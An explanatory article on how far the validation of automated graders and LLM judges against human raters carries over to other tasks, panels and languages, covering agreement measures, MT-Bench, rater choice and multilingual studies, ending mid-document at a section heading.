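# How far the validation of automated graders extends beyond the setting where it was done

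## What is an automated grader, and how is one validated?

An automated grader is a program that scores or labels the output of an AI system. Developers use graders to compare models, to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, to block harmful text and to supply the reward signal in training. People did most of this work until a few years ago, but they are slow and cost money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers in its documentation to prefer many test questions graded automatically, with a slightly weaker signal, over a few graded by hand.

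An automated grader replaces human raters, so researchers validate it by comparing its ratings with theirs. They have people and the grader rate the same sample of outputs, then report how often the two agree. The sample always covers some particular material, most often short English text, but the grader can be run on almost any text, including Swahili, a forty-turn conversation or the log of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools). Whether the validation is evidence of how well the grader works on such material depends first on what the validation measured.

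### Kinds of grader

The simplest automated graders are ordinary code. A string check compares the output with an expected text and returns pass or fail. A test suite, the usual grader for AI-written software, runs the code and checks what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which the AI system receives a reported problem from a popular Python project. The system's fix passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and no existing test breaks. Such graders are fast and reproducible, but brittle, because they reject valid answers in forms the test writer did not foresee.

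An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an output together with instructions for grading it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, classify these judges by their inputs and outputs. A judge may see one answer at a time, two side by side or a longer list, and it may return a score, a ranking or a selection of the best candidates. Many judges are general models with a carefully written prompt. Others are fine-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further on examples of grading written by people or by a stronger model. Microsoft offers one LLM grader that sorts text into categories and returns pass or fail, and another that returns a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI is phasing out a similar set.

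A reward model usually starts from a language model too, but it returns only a number. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its number as the reward when they train another model. A safety classifier returns a label such as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these classifiers, including Llama Guard, as guardrails. Llama Guard checks users' messages and the chatbot's replies against a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate speech and weapons.

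How a grader is compared with humans depends on the type of output it produces. A pass or fail can match a human verdict exactly, but a score such as 0.62 can be compared only after someone chooses a threshold or a way to relate the grader's scale to the human one.

### One validation from start to finish

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, validates its grader in a typical way. The grader is Qwen3-32B, a language model that reads a question, a reference answer and an agent's answer, and decides whether the agent was right. To validate it, the researchers drew 300 answers, 50 from each part of the benchmark, all from the results of a single model, GPT-5.2. At least two annotators labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and a majority vote settled disagreements, with a third annotator where necessary. The grader's labels matched the human ones on 278 of the 300 answers (92.67%),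 which the researchers took as a sign of "reliable alignment with human judgment".

This is a respectable validation by the standards of the field, and the researchers also publish the full table of matches and mismatches. But every step involves a choice that the final figure doesn't show, including which items to sample and how many. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are at hand, and rarely justify its size. With 300 items, sampling error alone leaves a margin of about three points on either side of 92.67%. That margin applies only to answers like the ones in the sample, so the 300 human-checked answers can't establish whether the grader does equally well on answers from a weaker model than GPT-5.2.

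The way researchers draw the sample can matter more than its size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks a safety judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93%, the best result of four judges. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses that the judge had labelled safe, so about one in eight of the responses it cleared was harmful. These misses matter more when the judge clears most of the responses it sees. If it flagged only a tenth of them, then at the same error rates it would catch 99 harmful responses in every 1,000 and miss 117, more than half of the harmful ones. The paper calls its published rates of harm "mild under-estimates", but whether they are mild depends on how many responses the judge flagged in the full set, which the 93% agreement doesn't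 show.

Another choice is whether to average agreement across different kinds of prompts. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models comply with norms of research integrity, three people labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement between the LLM judges and the human majority varied with the framing and was lowest for "covert" prompts, where the humans also agreed least with one another. A developer whose users mostly send covert requests would therefore see less agreement between the judges and humans than the overall figure suggests.

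A reader of such a validation needs to know at least how many people rated, how far they agreed with each other, how many items they saw and which measure the researchers used. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of how researchers evaluate text-generating systems, checks each paper for these details. The raters' agreement with each other affects everything else, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines in detail. The choice of measure also matters, because the same set of labels can make a grader look good on one measure and bad on another.

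### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. What counts as high depends on the task. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), human judges marking answers to trivia questions matched the group's majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Agreement that high would be surprising for judgments of a poem's quality. A more serious problem is that a grader can raise its percentage agreement by favoring whichever label is common.

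In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chatbot replies, human raters call 50 harmful. A grader flags 10 of those 50 and 10 harmless ones.

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grader: harmless | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Grader and humans give the same label to 950 replies, so agreement is 95%. A program that never flagged anything would also reach 95%.

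Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases (here, harmful replies) that the grader labels positive, which is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, which is 940 out of 950, or about 99%. The sensitivity estimate uses only the 50 harmful replies, however large the whole sample is, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 11% to 33% plausible.

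Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. Humans call 5% of the replies harmful and the grader calls 2% harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of the replies and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so $p_e$ is 0.932. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0. By a common convention 0.26 counts as "fair", which seems generous for a safety grader that misses four in five harmful replies.

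Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right choice when one label is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), on chatbots' replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa because it handles unbalanced labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it does not handle them well enough, since kappa can fall toward zero for a rare label even when the grader handles that label well. The example partly supports both positions. Unlike percentage agreement, kappa exposes the do-nothing program. But if the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to a set in which half the replies are harmful, agreement falls from 95% to about 59% and kappa falls from 0.26 to 0.19. Because both figures can change while the grader's error rates stay the same,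 they are hard to carry from one setting to another.

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, prefer Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It does not depend on the mix of labels, though it can still change if the harmful replies in a new setting are harder to detect. When a grader is used to compare two models, the difference it measures is the true difference multiplied by J. In the example J is about 0.19, so if one model produced harmful replies ten percentage points more often than another, the grader would show a gap of about two points. The choice of measure can also decide which grader a team adopts. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations and had a J of 0.49, while the one with 85% accuracy missed 20 and had a J of 0.61.

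For graders that give scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures whether they put the items in the same order. Neither measures whether the scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that always scores a little lower than people do, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. This may be harmless if the scores are only used to rank systems, but it matters when there is a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026) points out that in grading German legal answers, a uniformly strict judge could correlate well with examiners and still fail candidates who should pass.

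These gaps appear in real validations. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports judges that matched human ratings up to 79% of the time, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.44. In *RECITE* (2026), a study of revising eligibility criteria, ten experts supplied 200 ratings to compare with those of a single LLM judge. Kappa was 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, with partial credit for near misses, but 0.292 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The paper reports both and uses the 0-to-4 scale as its main measure because a yes or no discards partial agreement, which is a defensible reason. A reader deciding whether to trust the judge to accept or reject a revision needs the yes-or-no kappa.

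### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The best-known validation of an LLM judge is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions in English, each with one follow-up, and divided them equally among eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Six models answered, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged pairs of these answers. Because LLM judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie.

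With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time on the first turn, and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures rose to 85% and 81%. The paper's abstract gives only "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans, and does not mention ties. Leaving them out reduces the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 votes to 859. It also makes the task easier, since a judge choosing at random would score 50% instead of 33%. On a scale like kappa's, where random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, GPT-4 scores roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

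LLM judges also handle ties badly. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged answers that users had voted on in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two anonymous models. It declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries.

The figure also depends on which six models were compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which are easy to tell apart. A developer choosing between two versions of the same product would see agreement near 70%.

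Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one preference. They expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test this.

Later publications use the 80% figure in contexts well beyond two-turn questions. Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* cites MT-Bench when explaining why LLM judges can reach "80%+ agreement with human evaluators on general tasks". Comet's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide to evaluating apps and agents, also relies on MT-Bench, but explains that 80% is only the rate at which people agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge* by Naminas (2025), head of a data-labelling company, states "80% agreement with human preferences" without conditions in its opening summary.

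The software company Pydantic uses the MT-Bench result to support a broader claim, that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Some evidence in the original paper fits that claim poorly. GPT-4 with its default prompt accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, and it could misjudge answers even to an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. Giving the judge a reference answer that GPT-4 had first worked out on its own cut the failures to 3 in 20.

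Researchers have also extended the result beyond what was tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) says LLM judges have spread to new languages partly because they are perceived to correlate highly with human judgment, which researchers have often checked in only a few languages. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the MT-Bench study does not directly establish whether smaller models, such as those people run on their own computers, judge as reliably. A validation covers only the grader tested, including its model version and prompt, and LLM judges in general have never been validated.

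### Validated domain and claimed domain

A grader's validated domain is the set of languages, tasks, output types, graded models and human raters that the comparison with human ratings covered. Its claimed domain is the range of uses for which someone says or implies that it works. The claim is often implied. For example, a product page that names no language leaves each buyer to assume that theirs is included. The two domains can differ in at least seven ways, shown here with MT-Bench as the example validation.

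| Dimension | What the MT-Bench comparison covered | A use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Replies in Swahili |
| Length | Two turns | A forty-turn conversation |
| Task | Preference between answers to open-ended questions | Spotting dangerous medical advice |
| Medium | Text | Images or recorded speech |
| Graded models | Six models available in 2023 | Two near-equal versions of a 2026 model |
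| Raters | 58 people, mostly graduate students | The standards of practising nurses |
| Time | Questions and answers from 2023 | Questions about later events |

External validity is how far a finding holds for people, materials, settings and times other than those studied. For a grader, the finding is its measured agreement with human raters, which has external validity if it would be about the same in the claimed domain.

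An automated grader's agreement with human raters may not carry over from one setting to another, even within ordinary text. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 sets of human ratings. The models were reliable on some tasks, but their performance varied substantially with the property they were judging, the expertise of the human raters and whether a person or a machine had written the text. A real deployment often changes several conditions at once. If a bank uses a judge validated in English to grade long support conversations in Portuguese, it has changed the language, the length, the task and probably the graded model, and it has no measurement of how well the judge agrees with human raters for that combination.

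## What does agreement with human raters show?

Agreement with human raters is indirect evidence that a grader measures what it should, even when the setting stays the same. Measurement researchers call the quality a grader should measure, such as correctness or harmfulness, its construct. Human ratings are also measurements of that construct, and they can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. If raters all reward long answers, they will agree closely with one another and with a grader that does the same, whether or not the long answers are better.

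### The same judge with two panels

Human ratings can depend heavily on who gives them. SummEval collected ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval released the two groups' ratings separately and reported almost no correlation between them.

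Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined how this affects the validation of an LLM judge. Six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rated all the summaries, and Narayanan correlated each model's scores with each panel's average. The first two rows show the results for the largest judge.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
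|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert panel | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowd panel | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Expert panel and crowd panel | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The judge would look decent to a researcher who had only the expert ratings and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings. From the smallest to the largest of the judge models, the average correlation with the experts rises from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd stays between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the judge's do.

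Each crowdworker's ratings predict those of the other four quite well, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The reliability of the panel's average rating is 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, depending on the criterion. Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. For coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. The correction assumes that the panel measured the right thing, only imprecisely.

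To find out what the crowd did measure, Narayanan computed how much of the variation in the ratings a grouping of the summaries explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the groups' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Grouping SummEval's summaries by the system that wrote them explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what random shuffling gives. Grouping them by news article explains 11% to 16% of the crowdworkers' variation, against 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were responding to something that all sixteen summaries of an article share, perhaps the story itself. Their ratings are therefore no help in comparing summarisation systems, which is what SummEval is for.

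The study can't show why the panels diverged. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the panels differed in more than expertise. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges. Narayanan checked 13 resources that researchers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval allows this comparison item by item, so nobody knows how common such divergence is.

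Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same summaries. They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three criteria, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which is worse than chance. The task wording may partly explain this, because the instructions told the judges to look for formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. A simple classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached an agreement of 0.56 to 0.60 with the experts on fluency. So a model may still encode the relevant information when its reported scores agree poorly with the experts.

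### When the raters disagree with each other

Researchers usually reduce several people's ratings to a median or a majority and treat the result as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tests how this affects comparisons between automated graders and people, using three software engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated how well a programmer's note on a code change explained the reason for it. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the notes. On half of the notes, their scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

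On those contested notes, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63. People's agreement with the median of the other five raters was 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. People agreed with one another at only 0.40, but that figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's because a median is less noisy than any one person's rating and so easier to match.

Selecting the items on which a panel disagreed can also create an apparent lead for an automated judge, because the panel's members are bound to look bad on those items and any outsider will look good by comparison. On a benchmark of code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place "beat" the remaining raters on contested items by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, though the gap for code readability could be due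 to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

A common argument for an automated judge is that it agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, comparing pairs of AI-written research reports, matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs, and the margin of error for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. Even with more data, the arithmetic of the comparison would favour the judge. Suppose experts split 70–30 on every pair. Two experts drawn at random would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picked the more popular side would match an expert 70% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice may be all the judge's users need, but the higher agreement rate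 doesn't show that its judgment is better than an expert's.

An average agreement score can also hide which items the disagreements fall on. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that overall agreement gives little information about whether judges and people find the same items hard. This matters to a team that relies on the judge to identify difficult cases and sends only those to human reviewers.

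### Does the verdict change when the quality does?

A direct way to test whether a grader measures its construct is to edit a text so that the construct changes and see whether the verdict changes too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where the construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits to sentences, such as reordering clauses or changing the formatting, left the claim as strong as before. Others made it overreach by widening its scope ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins") or raising its strength ("may improve" becomes "improves"). Three people who didn't know which version had been edited judged whether each edit had worked, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority confirmed.

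Each judge $J$ then gets two scores:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x_{\text{same}})], \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x_{\text{changed}})]$$

$S$ is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and $R$ is the share of real changes that alter it. Both are necessary, because a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Most earlier work on judges' biases measures only $S$, by testing whether length, order or formatting changes the verdict.

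The seven judges were steady (average $S$ = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts (average $R$ = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an $R$ of 0.56. Wider scope changed the verdict in 38% of cases and greater strength in 26%. Deleting a hedge changed it in only 21%, although human readers recognised hedge deletions about as reliably as the other edits.

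Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that $S$ was at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms. All seven judges are fairly light models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, an ordinary validation would probably miss this weakness, because answers from two different models differ in many ways at once, and a judge can often pick the better one from cues that are only correlated with quality.

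Chen and colleagues trained a predictor to guess which of two answers a benchmark labels as preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words. It was right on 55% to 67% of pairs across four public benchmarks, where random guessing would give 50%. In three of them, the preferred answer follows from how the benchmark's creators built the pairs. Only MT-Bench uses human votes, and the predictor did best there, at 67.4%. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, with ties excluded, is therefore better compared with about 67% than with 50%, although the 85% and 67% figures may not be based on exactly the same votes.

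This doesn't prove that the voters were rewarding length or neat formatting. The stronger models in MT-Bench may also have written longer answers, which would make length a real sign of quality. The votes alone can't separate these explanations, but a benchmark can be designed to do so. RM-Bench partly does this by including every answer in three styles, and the surface predictor reached only 54.7% on it.

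### A judge that answered a different question

Sometimes a grader does the wrong task well. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents working as a team hallucinate more when each receives everything the others write. The hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.66, which looked like errors spreading from one agent to the next. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew the claim in November.

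In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. An LLM judge flagged any statement incompatible with a list of six true facts. If the planner wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, the judge could flag the sentence for mentioning a wrong destination, even though the planner had caught the error. When the agents communicated more, they had more of each other's mistakes to report, so the measured rate of flagged statements rose.

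The June runs had kept only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment, in which the rate had risen from 0.29 to 0.55. Three judges from three companies labelled each fact as wrongly asserted, attributed to someone else, correct or absent. Sharing all messages raised the rate by 0.20 when every mention of a wrong value was counted. When only values an agent asserted as its own were counted, the rate changed by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and none asserted it.

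When the new judges counted mentions, they agreed with the original judge at a kappa of 0.71, so the original judge was reasonably good at finding contradictions. People following the same instruction would probably have flagged many of the same sentences. Comparing the judge with them would have made it look sound, even though it would have favoured teams whose agents don't mention each other's errors.

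The evidence that errors did not spread is weaker than the evidence for the distinction. It comes from ten trials with full message sharing, and no human has yet checked the labels. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, the rate of asserted errors fell by 0.05 when both judges had to label an error as asserted, and rose by 0.02 when one judge's label was enough. Mentions rose under both rules.

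### What researchers check in practice

Researchers have mainly supported the use of LLM judges in place of human raters by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Measurement theory calls this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an accepted measure of the same construct. The correlation supports the judges only if the human ratings are valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of generated text often aren't, because researchers define their criteria loosely and differ in how they collect the ratings.

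Automated judges have been given different instructions for SummEval's fluency criterion from those the human raters followed. The original raters considered whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and compared five summaries at a time. One later paper gave its judge a scale from 1 to 3 and a new definition that included word choice. Another kept the original wording but described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. Correlating any of these judges' scores with the original ratings therefore compares answers to two different questions.

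The other assumptions have problems too. Judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. At scale, developers may use related models to produce training data and to grade the model trained on it, which inflates the scores. The savings leave out harm to crowdworkers and the environment, which is a reason not to use judges but doesn't affect the accuracy of their scores. The paper is a position paper, and it collects known failures without measuring how often they occur.

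For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 papers that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. For 39 of the tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measure, usually human labels, and for eight they reported no validation. One comparison covered 50 of 68,000 posts. Two thirds of the tasks with some validation had only one kind. In 29 tasks, the researchers never defined the concept and referred to it with a word or short phrase such as "offensive".

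Desai and colleagues warn that checking new systems only against earlier measurements can carry old mistakes into them. Some papers in their collection also looked for outside evidence. One tested whether a model's sentiment scores predicted symptoms of depression over time. A developer could similarly check whether answers a grader rates as helpful lead to fewer repeat questions from users.

### Is a well-chosen panel enough?

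Defenders of human agreement can accept much of this and still argue that a well-chosen panel is the best evidence available. For some constructs people are the final authority, since a reply can't be comforting if nobody finds it comforting. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer on subjective tasks. Its own judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. On two of its three tasks, however, the judge's correlation with the human consensus was below 0.2, and the two sets of scores shared less than 3% of their variation. If human agreement is that low, matching it is little reason to use the scores.

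Agreement with human raters is much stronger evidence for an automated grader when the raters agree on what they are rating. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its automated judges with five experts on three labels. The judges' kappas with the pooled expert labels were between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts on each label. The judges also agreed well with each expert individually.

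Choosing the human raters is the difficult part. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers agreed poorly with trained experts (median kappa of 0.33) and gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Experts are the natural choice if the construct is skill in a taught method of support, but crowdworkers are more suitable if it is whether ordinary people feel supported. Agreement within a panel doesn't show that it is the right one either. In SummEval's first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49), and they reached 0.71 only after seeing each other's scores. A team that chose the more consistent panel after one round would have picked the crowdworkers, whose ratings don't distinguish between the systems.

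In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice between experts and crowdworkers matters when raters pick the better of two chatbot answers. On 2,885 comparisons where two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers also agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The six models still ranked in the same order. Much of that stability comes from the small number of models. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the panel would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. All three LLM judges tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, the opposite of what happened on SummEval. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge leans towards the experts. Hiring experts doesn't guarantee a single answer either, since the two experts on an item disagreed half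 the time across the whole dataset.

A judge can agree well with a suitable human panel and still err consistently in one direction. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two judges to decide whether a model's responses followed a documented cultural norm, and their kappas with human annotators were 0.72 and 0.73. The annotators found that 59% of the responses followed the norm, but the judges found about 49%, because they were stricter than the annotators in most disagreements. A compliance rate based only on the judges would be about ten points too low.

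Agreement with a panel is good evidence only that the grader gives roughly the ratings these people would give, under these instructions, on material like this. To treat the scores as a measure of quality, a developer also needs evidence that the panel's ratings distinguish the systems under comparison and that the grader's scores change when quality changes. Narayanan's check on the panel requires no new ratings if the researchers kept each rater's scores and a record of which system produced each output.

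## Do graders tested in English work in other languages?

Suppose a company has checked an LLM judge against English-speaking raters and now wants to use it in Bengali. The company needs to know whether the judge agrees with native Bengali speakers. It may also want to know whether the judge gives a Bengali answer the same verdict as an English answer with the same content, and whether it ranks competing models correctly.

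A judge can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a judge that calls every answer correct is consistent across languages but useless. If a judge adds a point to every answer written in Bengali, it will disagree with native raters on most of those scores but may still rank the models correctly.

### How often researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reports a search of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language technology, as it stood in November 2025. The search found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mention multilingual work or low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training models. In 33 of the 49, a language model actually evaluated output.

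Of those 33 papers, 23 compare the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two check only whether the judge is consistent with itself, and eight make no direct check. Some of the 23 make that comparison only in English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only on an existing English set, so the paper doesn't show how well the judge works in the other four languages.

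Another team translated MT-Bench into Arabic and kept the same judge model. The team cited the original English results as evidence that the judge was reliable, and did not repeat the comparison with human judgments in Arabic. Three of the eight papers without a direct check used automated graders on text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage.

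The search would have missed a paper that names a specific language, such as Estonian, but has no word like "multilingual" in its title or abstract. The counts therefore describe these 33 papers better than they describe the whole field.

### Agreement with native speakers

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 ratings from native speakers of ten Indian languages. Native speakers also wrote 20 prompts for each language, half of them about local culture, and thirty models answered them. Three people and GPT-4 then did the same two tasks, choosing the better of two answers and rating single answers for hallucinations, language and overall quality.

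Across all prompts, people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.54 when they compared answers, and GPT-4 agreed with their combined verdict at 0.49. The gap was much wider on single answers, with a kappa of 0.49 among people and 0.31 between GPT-4 and people. Agreement also varied with the type of prompt.

| Task and prompts | People with one another | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers, cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
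| Better of two answers, other prompts | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Rating one answer, cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rating one answer, other prompts | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 also graded too generously, missing hallucinations and grammatical mistakes that native speakers noticed. When people found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

Judges newer than GPT-4 also have trouble matching native speakers' ratings of open-ended answers. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 with human ratings of response quality in 47 language varieties and found a correlation of 0.30. When GPT-6.1 had to choose between two responses that people had rated differently, it picked the higher-rated one 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on summaries in ten languages, with a correlation of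 0.63. The paper's overall figures do not separate English from the other languages, so the 0.30 may be due more to the difficulty of rating open-ended answers than to the languages.

In a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, an LLM judge and human annotators decided whether two models' responses to risky prompts were acceptable (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

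Kiswahili surprisingly did better than Japanese and French, which have far more text for training. The institutes divided the languages among themselves, usually with few reviewers for each, so part of the difference may come from how strict the annotators were. The most common cause of disagreement was that a response would open with a warning and then give the harmful information anyway, and the judge would accept it. This had little to do with language and also happened in English.

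LLM judges do better when the distinction they have to make is obvious. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tests whether models will write misinformation on request, and its three LLM judges only had to tell compliance from refusal. They typically matched human annotators on more than 85% of responses, although agreement was lower and less stable in Igbo.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) shows that an automated grader's agreement with a human can vary widely by criterion within a single language. One human annotator and an automated judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1,238 responses on four criteria. On one criterion they agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.83. On two others kappa was about 0.1, and the judge's average scores were 0.57 and 0.51, while the annotator's were both 0.05. On the fourth, the judge's average was twice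 the annotator's (1.56 against 0.77), but their scores had a correlation of 0.88, so the judge differed mostly by scoring higher. Because there was only one annotator, some of these gaps could reflect that person's standards.

High percentage agreement can be as misleading in other languages as it is in English. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) compared the LLM judge Command-A with native speakers of eight languages, who chose between a speech model's answers and a baseline's. Agreement was 75.6% for one speech model and 52.4% for another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 for both. The paper concludes that the judge captures human preferences "to a reasonable extent", but a kappa of 0.19 is weak support for that conclusion.

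### The same content in another language

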